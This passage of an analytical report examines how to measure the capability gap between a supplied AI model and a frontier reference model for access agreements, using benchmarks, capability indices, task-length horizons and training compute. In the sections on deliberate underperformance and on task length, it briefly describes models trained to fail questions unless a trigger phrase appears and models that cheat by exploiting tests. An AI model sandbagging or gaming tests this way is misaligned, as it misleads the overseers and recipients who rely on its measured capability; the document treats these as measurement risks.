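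For a lag clause, the better harness is the one the recipient will have. The developer's harness fits a recipient that uses the developer's own service with all its features. A plain harness is more accurate for a recipient that gets only the weights and has to build the rest itself. Either way, both models need the same kind of access and the same budget.

Smaller technical changes can also use up much of a 20-point allowance. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased the number of tokens a model could use tenfold, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It reran only some recent, strong models, so an older model's score could still reflect the smaller token budget. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, worth almost 17 points, and it generally marked such problems wrong.

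### Faulty tests and training exposure

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems used in the earlier example of configuration, has a different weakness. The problems come from public code, so models may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

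OpenAI's staff audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name not given in the problem, and others checked for features the problem did not require. The audit covered only problems that a strong model found difficult to solve, so the rate may differ for the other 362. The faulty problems, about 82 in all, still make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

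OpenAI looked for training exposure by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. If exposure explained all 31, it would account for about 6 points of the model's score. These results are evidence of exposure, but they do not measure how much it raised each model's score. Part of the gap between two models' scores could come from differences in what they saw in training.

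Rebuilding a test can give some idea of how much familiarity with its tasks raises scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's score on a cybersecurity benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the benchmark excluded historical vulnerabilities. The new tasks may also be harder, so familiarity may not explain the whole drop.

### Training to the test and deliberate underperformance

The exposure that OpenAI found may all have been accidental, but a lag clause would give developers a reason to train on benchmark questions deliberately. Training a model on benchmark B's questions, or on close imitations of them, costs far less than improving the model in general. Under a maximum gap, a developer would do this to raise the supplied model's score, and the recipient would discover only in use that the model was less capable than its score suggested. Under a minimum gap, the developer would raise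 the reference model's score instead, to make the gap look larger.

A developer can improve its reported scores without any training by running a test several times and publishing the best result, or by publishing only the tests on which its model does well. Amin (2026) notes in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* that most scores for frontier models come from the companies themselves and that independent checks follow weeks or months later. A clause that let the supplier choose the benchmark after seeing the results would offer very little protection against selective reporting.

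Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, lowers a score instead, so the targets are reversed. A developer could do this simply by choosing a low reasoning setting. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score on the Standard harness fell from 62.7% at maximum effort to 17.5% at low effort. A developer could also train a model to fail certain kinds of question unless the prompt contains a particular phrase.

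Sandbagging is hard to prove because a model that is holding back gives the same wrong answers as one that lacks the ability. One defence is to let both parties, or an independent tester, try to raise each model's score within an agreed budget, and to count the highest result. This works only if someone outside the developer can test the reference model, which may be the one the supplier least wants to give outsiders access to. It also doesn't correct scores inflated by training to the test.

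### Secret questions and neutral harnesses

Benchmarks can keep their questions secret to prevent developers from training on them. FrontierMath has made only two Tier 4 problems public, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI, could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. That does not mean OpenAI trained on them, but a recipient could not have checked whether it did.

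Testing can also leak questions, because a developer that hosts its own model receives every question a tester sends. Epoch AI avoided this with DeepSeek-V3.2 by running the model on another company's servers, which was possible because DeepSeek had published the weights. Most models in an access agreement would run only on the developer's computers, so the tester would need either a contract that forbids the developer to keep the questions or a sealed system that prevents the developer from keeping them.

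Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. FrontierMath's errors persisted for a long time partly because few people could see its math problems. An independent body could hold the questions, show a random sample to both parties' experts each year, and then stop using those questions.

Neutral harnesses already exist. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a run in which the benchmark's maintainers tested current models with their own small agent, because the results did not come from the models' developers. A common harness prevents the supplier from choosing the settings, but it also penalises models that depend on features it lacks, as Sol's scores show. ARC Prize now publishes clearly labelled results from both harnesses, and an agreement could require the same and specify which result counts.

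### Replacing benchmarks before they saturate

Introducing a new test every year may be too slow to avoid saturation. Tier 4 was too hard for a 20-point clause until the best score passed 20%, which happened by January 2026. It had saturated by September, so it was usable for about eight months.

The replacement may be no better. In February OpenAI recommended that developers move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

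A new test can also be too hard. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, so no model can have learned a solution from earlier literature unless someone overlooked it. Five models were tested on the same harness with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. All five would satisfy a maximum gap of 20 points, and no model could satisfy a minimum gap of that size.

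It is therefore better to replace a benchmark at a set score, for example when the best model passes 70%, than on a set date. The parties would need a successor ready in advance, on which current models already score in the middle of the range. They should also run both models on both tests before switching, because a 20-point gap on one test is not equivalent to a 20-point gap on another. The agreement needs a fallback for when no suitable successor exists. Combining many benchmarks into one index makes the clause less dependent on any single test.

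### Scoring by domain

One benchmark covers one kind of work, and models have different strengths. Amin found that the five best coding models in his data were within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a test of graduate-level science. Under a clause that used only the coding test, the five would count as nearly equal. His paper is a single-author preprint that relies mostly on companies' own figures, but the pattern is consistent with saturation on the coding test.

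A separate limit for each domain suits both parties better. The recipient can ask for a maximum gap in the work it cares about, such as software or medicine, while the supplier limits only the capabilities it considers dangerous. Fable 5 already works roughly this way, since its safeguards restrict cybersecurity but leave it strong in mathematics. That restriction might lower the model's average score across domains by only a few points, yet a recipient that needed the model to defend its networks could get far less capability than it would expect from that average.

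Each domain needs its own test, and each test has to be hard enough that models don't saturate it. More tests mean more accidental failures. If an honest supplier has a 5% chance of missing each limit through random variation, and the results are independent, it will miss at least one of ten limits about 40% of the time. The agreement should allow a margin for error on each test, or require a second run before a failure counts as a breach.

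## Gaps on capability indices and task-length measures

A capability index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can still separate models after any one of its tests has saturated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the ECI.

A drafter can use an index to define the lag in points or in months. A clause in points might read, "The supplied model shall score no more than 8 points below the reference model." A clause in months might read, "The supplied model shall score at least as high as the best reference model did six months ago."

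### How overlapping tests make one scale

The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%, and its score rises towards 100% as C rises further above D. The slope sets how fast the score rises. If all the tasks on a benchmark are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small increase in capability takes models from failing most of the tasks to solving most of them.

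Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, but overlapping results reveal them. Suppose there are two benchmarks, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | 50% | Not taken | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| D (newest) | Not taken | 88% | 4 |

The easy test places models A, B and C at about 0, 2 and 3 on the scale. Models B and C also took the hard test, so their scores can place that test on the same scale. Model C scored 50%, so the hard test's difficulty is 3. Model B, one unit lower, scored 12%, so the test's slope is 2. Model D did not take the easy test, but its score of 88% on the hard test places it at 4. This puts models A and D 4 units apart, even though they took no test in common.

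Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues chose the values that minimized the squared errors across 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The calculation takes seconds and the code is public, so a recipient could repeat it. Checking the input scores is harder. Some come from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others come from outside sources that may run each model differently.

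The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI rescales the results and puts GPT-5 at 150. A gap of eight points therefore means little without a familiar comparison. In a table Epoch AI published in May 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 24 points apart.

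### A gap in points

Seven models from that table can serve as an example. Suppose an agreement names them as its successive reference models:

| Model | Released | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 | 150.2–162.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 | 153.1–164.2 |
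| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 | 154.4–164.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 | 155.1–165.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 155.8–167.5 |

Once GPT-5.5 Pro is the reference model, a maximum gap of 8 points requires the supplied model to score at least 151.35. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 152.58, would pass and GPT-5 would fail. Because the scale has no maximum, the requirement keeps rising with the frontier, whereas a percentage score on a single test cannot go above 100%.

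The uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro, though, is almost 12 points wide, which is more than the gap the clause is meant to regulate. The difference between two models' scores is probably less uncertain than this suggests, because models scored on the same tests share some of the error, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The agreement should require a range for that difference, which the published ranges do not provide.

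The ECI also gives all versions of a model the same score, whatever their settings. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 at low, medium, high and extra-high reasoning effort, all with a score of 153.72. A supplier could use that score to meet an index clause and then provide only the low setting. An index clause therefore needs the same rule on settings and tools as a calendar clause.

### From points to months

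The supplied model's score can be converted to a calendar lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag of a model released on date D with score S as D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored S or more.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.60. Gemini 3 Pro was the first of the seven reference models to score at least that much, and counting from its release gives a lag of five months. Because that release raised the frontier from 150.00 directly to 153.45, two other starting dates are also defensible. Counting from GPT-5, the last reference model to score below Kimi K2.6, gives more than eight months. A straight line between the two releases puts the frontier at 151.60 in late September 2025, which gives just under seven months. A supplier bound to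 a maximum lag will argue for the first method, because it makes the supplied model look most recent, so the clause should specify which method applies.

A small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.1 on 7 April with a score of 149.94, only 1.66 points below Kimi K2.6. The first reference model to score at least as high is GPT-5, so yaroslavvb's rule puts GLM-5.1 eight months behind. The 1.66-point difference adds three months to the lag, although it is well within the uncertainty of either score.

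Epoch AI's May analysis found that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. It compared the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. Dividing the 8 points by the pace of progress gives yet another answer. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier gained about 0.69 units a year on their scale after April 2024. If their scale and the ECI are lined up at GPT-4 and GPT-5, that is about 16 ECI points a year, so 8 points would take six months.

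These figures can all be right, because the average gap in months and the average gap in points don't have to convert at a fixed rate when the frontier moves in jumps. But a clause specifying "8 points (four months)" would create two different obligations, which could lead to a dispute.

Even with these problems, the conversion fixes the worst fault of a plain age limit, which is that a new but weak model can satisfy it. GPT-5.4 nano, a very small model that OpenAI released in March 2026, would satisfy a promise of "a model no more than six months old". It would not satisfy a promise to match the frontier as it stood six months ago, because it scores 146.23, below what GPT-5 had reached seven months earlier.

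### Five lags for one model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and several testers tried to measure how far it trailed the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. An analysis by yaroslavvb used the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models.

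| Measure | GLM-5.2 performs like | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Two months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) and short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

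Much of the spread comes from who picked the tests. CAISI (2026) had seen the same thing in the spring with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model looked about as capable as US models from two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which includes tests that are not public, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its suite in advance, so it could not have picked the tests that made DeepSeek look bad. The post *How far behind are open models* also finds that public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests might overstate the gap, because their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect the questions, and the hosting may make the models perform worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers.

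The gap also depends on the kind of work and its length. AISI's short tasks each test a specific skill, while its long exercise is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 fell further behind on the long exercise. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such exercises and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

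CAISI also switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full capabilities, so its comparison may understate the cybersecurity lag of a recipient that gets only the public versions.

A lag measured in months can also miss a jump at the frontier. AISI matched GLM-5.2 to a model from February, but two models from April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had since made some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. A clause that defined the lag in months would have put GLM-5.2 four months behind with or without those advances, while one that defined it in points would have reflected them.

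### Estimates of the US-China gap

Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the open-closed gap as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States. Until Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks in its headline and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model was at least four months behind and guessed six. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK and US government institutes, found it well behind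 on cyber skills. It reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the best US models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of its target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

The conversion rule alone can produce a very short lag. Flanders-China reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index and behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, so yaroslavvb's rule gives a lag of about five weeks when measured from Fable 5, whether Kimi K3 scored 1 point lower or 20. If Mythos Preview counts as a reference model and would have scored higher than Kimi K3, the lag becomes about three months, because selected organisations had Mythos Preview in April.

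By autumn the estimates pointed in opposite directions. In Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the gap had shrunk from 9% in May to 3%. The 3% figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single test with a maximum score. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap at up to nine months, assuming that tighter controls on chips and on copying from American models would slow Chinese developers. It also gave Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, adding benchmarks that pushed the Chinese models slightly further down.

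Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch AI finding of a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. This seems to be the October estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That estimate covers only cyber capabilities and uses a separate cyber version of the ECI, so a negotiator who read only the news story could mistake it for a gap in general capability.

The difference could decide whether a deal is worth signing, since the supplied model has to be better than the free open-weight ones. On Epoch AI's general index in May, open models were about four months behind the frontier, so a guarantee of access to a six-month-old frontier would have supplied a worse model than the free ones. On the cyber index in October, the same guarantee would have supplied a model about as good as the free ones. A valid comparison requires the same index, domain and conversion rule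 for both the guarantee and the open models.

### Scores that move after the fact

Old scores can change each time Epoch AI adds models and benchmarks and recalculates. In the data behind Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which put open models three months behind, OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 140 and 141. In the May 2026 table, the same version scores 141.63.

That is a small change, but there may have been larger ones. In October, Epoch AI described the open models' average gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the May table, o3 and GPT-5 are 2.73 points apart. Perhaps the October comparison was loose, or new data moved o3 up by several points. Ho and colleagues recommend using pairs of well-known models to make sense of the scale ("half a GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump"), but a drafter should not use such a pair as a legal yardstick. If a treaty had limited the lag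 to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, the permitted lag could have shrunk by more than half without anybody releasing a model.

The agreement can limit this by taking both models' scores from the same dated edition of the index, with the data and code archived. It shouldn't specify a threshold score such as 151.35, which is meaningful only within one edition. A new edition should apply only to models supplied after its release, so that a supplier who complied in March isn't in breach in June because the index was recalculated.

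### Which tests go in

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model's capability, though they acknowledge that this is not true. Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicts. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models do better. The assumption still works fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the method explains 81% of the variation on average.

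The choice of benchmarks can nevertheless decide a close case. Adding a coding test would tend to raise the scores of Claude models, and adding an image test would tend to raise those of Gemini models. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight in the ECI. If an agreement set a maximum gap, a supplier with a vote on the list of tests would favour tests on which its older model still does well. CAISI's weighting would leave less room for this. It gives each of its five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain, so a second coding test would not increase the influence of coding.

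In other respects, an index is harder to game than a single benchmark. A developer that trains a model on one test's questions raises only one of the scores that make up the index. To raise the index by several points, it would have to train on questions from many tests, some of which may be private.

Specialised models are a problem mostly for the supplier. A model built for one field may score poorly on most of the tests in an index, so its overall score can be far below the frontier even if it is the best in the world in that field. Under a minimum gap of 8 points, a specialised cyberattack model could qualify for export.

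Some systems have no score. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician held the best reported result on FrontierMath Tier 4 in May, but its entry in Epoch AI's table has no ECI, probably because it had taken too few tests. A laboratory's best unreleased model would also lack a score. If the reference model is supposed to include unreleased models, the supplier must also agree to have them tested. Otherwise, it can lower the measured frontier by keeping them out of the index.

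### Thin data at the top

A lag clause requires the index to be most accurate at the frontier, where it is based on the least evidence. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model 4 units above the difficulty should score 98.2% and a model 5 units above it should score 99.3%. One unit of capability, about the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, therefore changes the score by only 1.1 percentage points, which a few mistakes in the answer key are enough to hide.

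In CAISI's mathematics results, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of 58 school competition problems and Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, even though Mythos Preview scored almost twice as high on a test of rewriting software in another programming language (80.1% against 41.7%). The small gap in mathematics does not show that GLM-5.2 is better at the subject. Changing the prompt had a larger effect, as scores on these mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends.

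New, harder tests are of limited help, because a benchmark's difficulty is also hard to estimate when most models score near zero on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A frontier model that does well on such a benchmark gets a score that could drop later, as more models take the test and its estimated difficulty falls.

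Sometimes there are few test results because testers had limited access. In their joint assessment, the institutes could run only some of their usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted, so they based its position on their cyber scale on the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. They published this estimate with a wider margin of error than those for the other models. A treaty could require a minimum number of tests per domain for a score to count.

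### Task length as a scale

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

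A minister can understand that without knowing what an ECI point is, and the scale has no upper bound, because there is always a longer task. It also agrees quite well with the indices. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, while the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. Their conversion, with the time horizon in minutes, is:

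time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, has an estimated task length of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about three hours. With the two scales aligned as before, a model 8 ECI points ahead of another can handle tasks about three and a half times as long. This estimate is rough because it chains two statistical fits, but it gives the 8-point gap a practical meaning.

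A clause should set a ratio between the two time horizons: "The supplied model's 50% time horizon shall be at least a quarter of the reference model's." A difference in hours would not work for long. If both models' time horizons double, the difference in hours doubles too, even though the supplied model is no further behind in time. A ratio converts easily to months when the frontier's time horizon grows at a steady rate:

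lag in months = doubling time × log₂(reference time horizon ÷ supplied time horizon)

The trend that Ho and colleagues estimate works out to a doubling of task length about every four months. At that rate, a model that can complete tasks only a quarter as long as the leading model can is two doublings, or about eight months, behind.

The clause must also state the success rate, because the length of task a model can complete is shorter at higher success rates. A ministry that wants to leave an agent alone with a task will care more about the length at which the model succeeds 80% or 95% of the time. The ratio between two models' task lengths can also change with the success rate.

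### Where the tasks run out

The scale may have no upper bound, but METR has few tasks longer than 16 hours and considers measurements above that length unreliable. If a model succeeds on most of the available tasks, the length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond them, and the estimate of that length depends on a handful of long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve.

With so few long tasks, scoring decisions can affect the estimate more than any other factor. METR gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. If Sol were the reference model, a one-quarter clause would require a supplied model with a time horizon of about 3 hours, 18 hours or more than 67 hours. The lowest and highest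 values are more than four doublings apart. At four months per doubling, the choice of scoring rule moves the measured frontier by a year and a half, which is longer than almost any lag the parties would negotiate.

For a recipient that wants work done, a cheated run is a failure. A supplier worried about misuse may see it differently, because finding a way around a test can take considerable skill. The same rule has to apply to both models, but it can still affect the measured gap. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as failure lowers the reference model's time horizon more than the supplied model's, so the gap looks smaller than it would under another rule. Publishing each model's results with and without the cheated runs would at least show the parties how much the choice of rule changes the gap.

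Longer tasks would raise the limit on the time horizons that can be measured, but timing experts on them is expensive. Having three experts each do 50 tasks of 40 hours would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. The computing costs much less. A full run of AISI's 20-hour exercise cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If an agreement relies on time horizons, its parties should therefore fund new tasks from the start and have them ready before the old ones become too easy for the reference model.

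If that fails, a reading of "at least 16 hours" for the reference model still settles some cases. A quarter of 16 hours is 4 hours, so the threshold for the supplied model is at least 4 hours. A model with a time horizon of 3 hours is therefore certainly in breach of a maximum lag, or far enough behind to supply under a minimum lag. A model with a time horizon of 6 hours could be above or below the threshold, and the supplier and the recipient would have to determine its status some other way.

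## Generations of training compute

A clause based on training compute needs no test of what a model can do. It compares the two models' training compute in FLOP, which has no maximum and so cannot saturate. A compute generation is a tenfold step in that number:

generations behind = log₁₀(reference model's FLOP ÷ supplied model's FLOP)

A clause setting a maximum lag of one generation might read: "The supplier shall give the recipient access to a model trained with at least one-tenth of the reference model's compute." A minimum lag of one generation would forbid the supplier from providing any model trained with more than one-tenth of that compute.

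### Generations by name

Someone who hears "one generation behind" will probably think of product names, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5. Those names used to track training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), each whole number in the GPT series meant about 100 times as much compute as the one before, or two compute generations. GPT-4.5 was a half step, and Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect describing the team as "aiming for another 10x jump".

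GPT-5 broke the pattern by using less compute than GPT-4.5 in pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. On the old trend, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

The developer also chooses the names. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. If an agreement had promised the model with the previous whole number, the recipient would have been entitled to GPT-4, a model from March 2023, when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. If OpenAI had instead called its February model GPT-5 and its August model GPT-6, the recipient would have been entitled to the model now known as GPT-4.5. A clause should never define a generation by a name that the supplier's developer can change.

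### The case for counting compute

To train a large model, a developer must buy or rent chips and power them for weeks, and an auditor can check both. The usual calculation of training compute multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the utilisation rate, which is the share of peak speed the chips reach. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation rate for large runs.

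Outsiders can only roughly estimate GPT-6 Astra's training compute. OpenAI said it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, its largest run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose there were exactly 100,000, each with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A 60-day run at 30% utilisation would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a 120-day run at 50% would take about 1.3 × 10²⁷. These estimates are half a generation apart. An auditor with the developer's logs could replace the assumptions with actual values.

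Even without good logs, an auditor can use the hardware to set an upper limit on training compute, because no run can use more operations than its chips can perform. This limit helps most with a minimum lag, where the supplier has to show that the supplied model stayed below a certain amount of compute. A maximum lag requires proof that the developer used at least a certain amount, and a building plan reveals little about whether chips were busy or idle. The auditor also has to know about every site, because a single run can be spread across several clusters of chips. Lockwood notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way because it could not fit the run into one cluster.

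Developers already do some of this counting. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP, while the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶ (Sexton 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*). The developer knows a model's training compute when training ends, so the parties could settle the model's status before its release.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 at coding, search and many other useful tasks, yet a compute clause would rank it lower because it used less training compute. Epoch AI attributes this mismatch to changes in post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods of training models to reason made post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining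 compute.

Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. This cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million, a factor of about nine, or almost a whole compute generation. If the supplier's developers adopt such a method after training the reference model, they could export an equally capable model under a minimum lag of one generation. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks, but the problem would remain unless the estimate were far too high.

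A maximum lag measured in training compute disadvantages the recipient. If GPT-5 is the reference model, a supplier could provide GPT-4.5 and claim that it is ahead of the frontier.

OpenAI made this choice because post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or under half a generation more, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals.

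Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It reasoned that post-training could grow so fast only because it started from almost nothing, so further gains would soon require more total compute, and GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's description of Astra as its largest training run fits that forecast. Compute may therefore be a better guide to the relative capability of 2026 models than it was for 2025 models, but a drafter can't know when another new method will make it less reliable.

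### The missing figures

Anyone applying a compute clause today would lack the training compute figures it requires. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP contains no closed model from 2026. In July 2026, its largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Informal estimates put Claude Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but they are based on chip supply, not on anything Anthropic has disclosed.

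Epoch AI's estimates for older models show how the measure behaves:

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Generations behind Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 |

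If Grok 3 were the reference model, a minimum lag of one generation would allow the supplier to provide Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not GPT-4.5. GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are only a fifth of a generation apart, although GPT-4 was released almost two years earlier.

These estimates are too imprecise for a treaty. For several closed models, Epoch AI inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tried the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the error could plausibly reach a factor of five, or 0.7 of a generation. A clause that used this method would also depend on benchmark scores again, which measuring the lag in compute was meant to avoid. Epoch AI's estimate for Sora Turbo, a video model, is even less precise, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, or two generations.

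A compute clause therefore works only if the supplier's developers agree to declare their figures and let someone check them.

### What to count

Suppose they do agree. They still have to decide which operations count as training. The invented figures below add one kind of compute at a time, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, and apply the same rule to both models:

| What counts | Reference model | Supplied model | Ratio | Within one generation? |
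|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 70 | 8 | 8.8 | Yes |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 100 | 9 | 11.1 | No |
| Plus making synthetic data | 110 | 15 | 7.3 | Yes |
| Plus discarded runs and experiments | 220 | 18 | 12.2 | No |
| Plus training the model's "teacher" | 220 | 68 | 3.2 | Yes |

The supplied model crosses the line at every step, although nothing about either model has changed.

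**Reinforcement learning** is a part of post-training in which the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards good attempts. The compute it used was once small enough to ignore. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, so a count that left it out would soon miss much of the total. But much of this compute goes to running the model to produce attempts, which looks like ordinary use or testing. A developer that wants to export under a minimum lag could record it as testing. California's law partly prevents this by counting compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with that of the original run.

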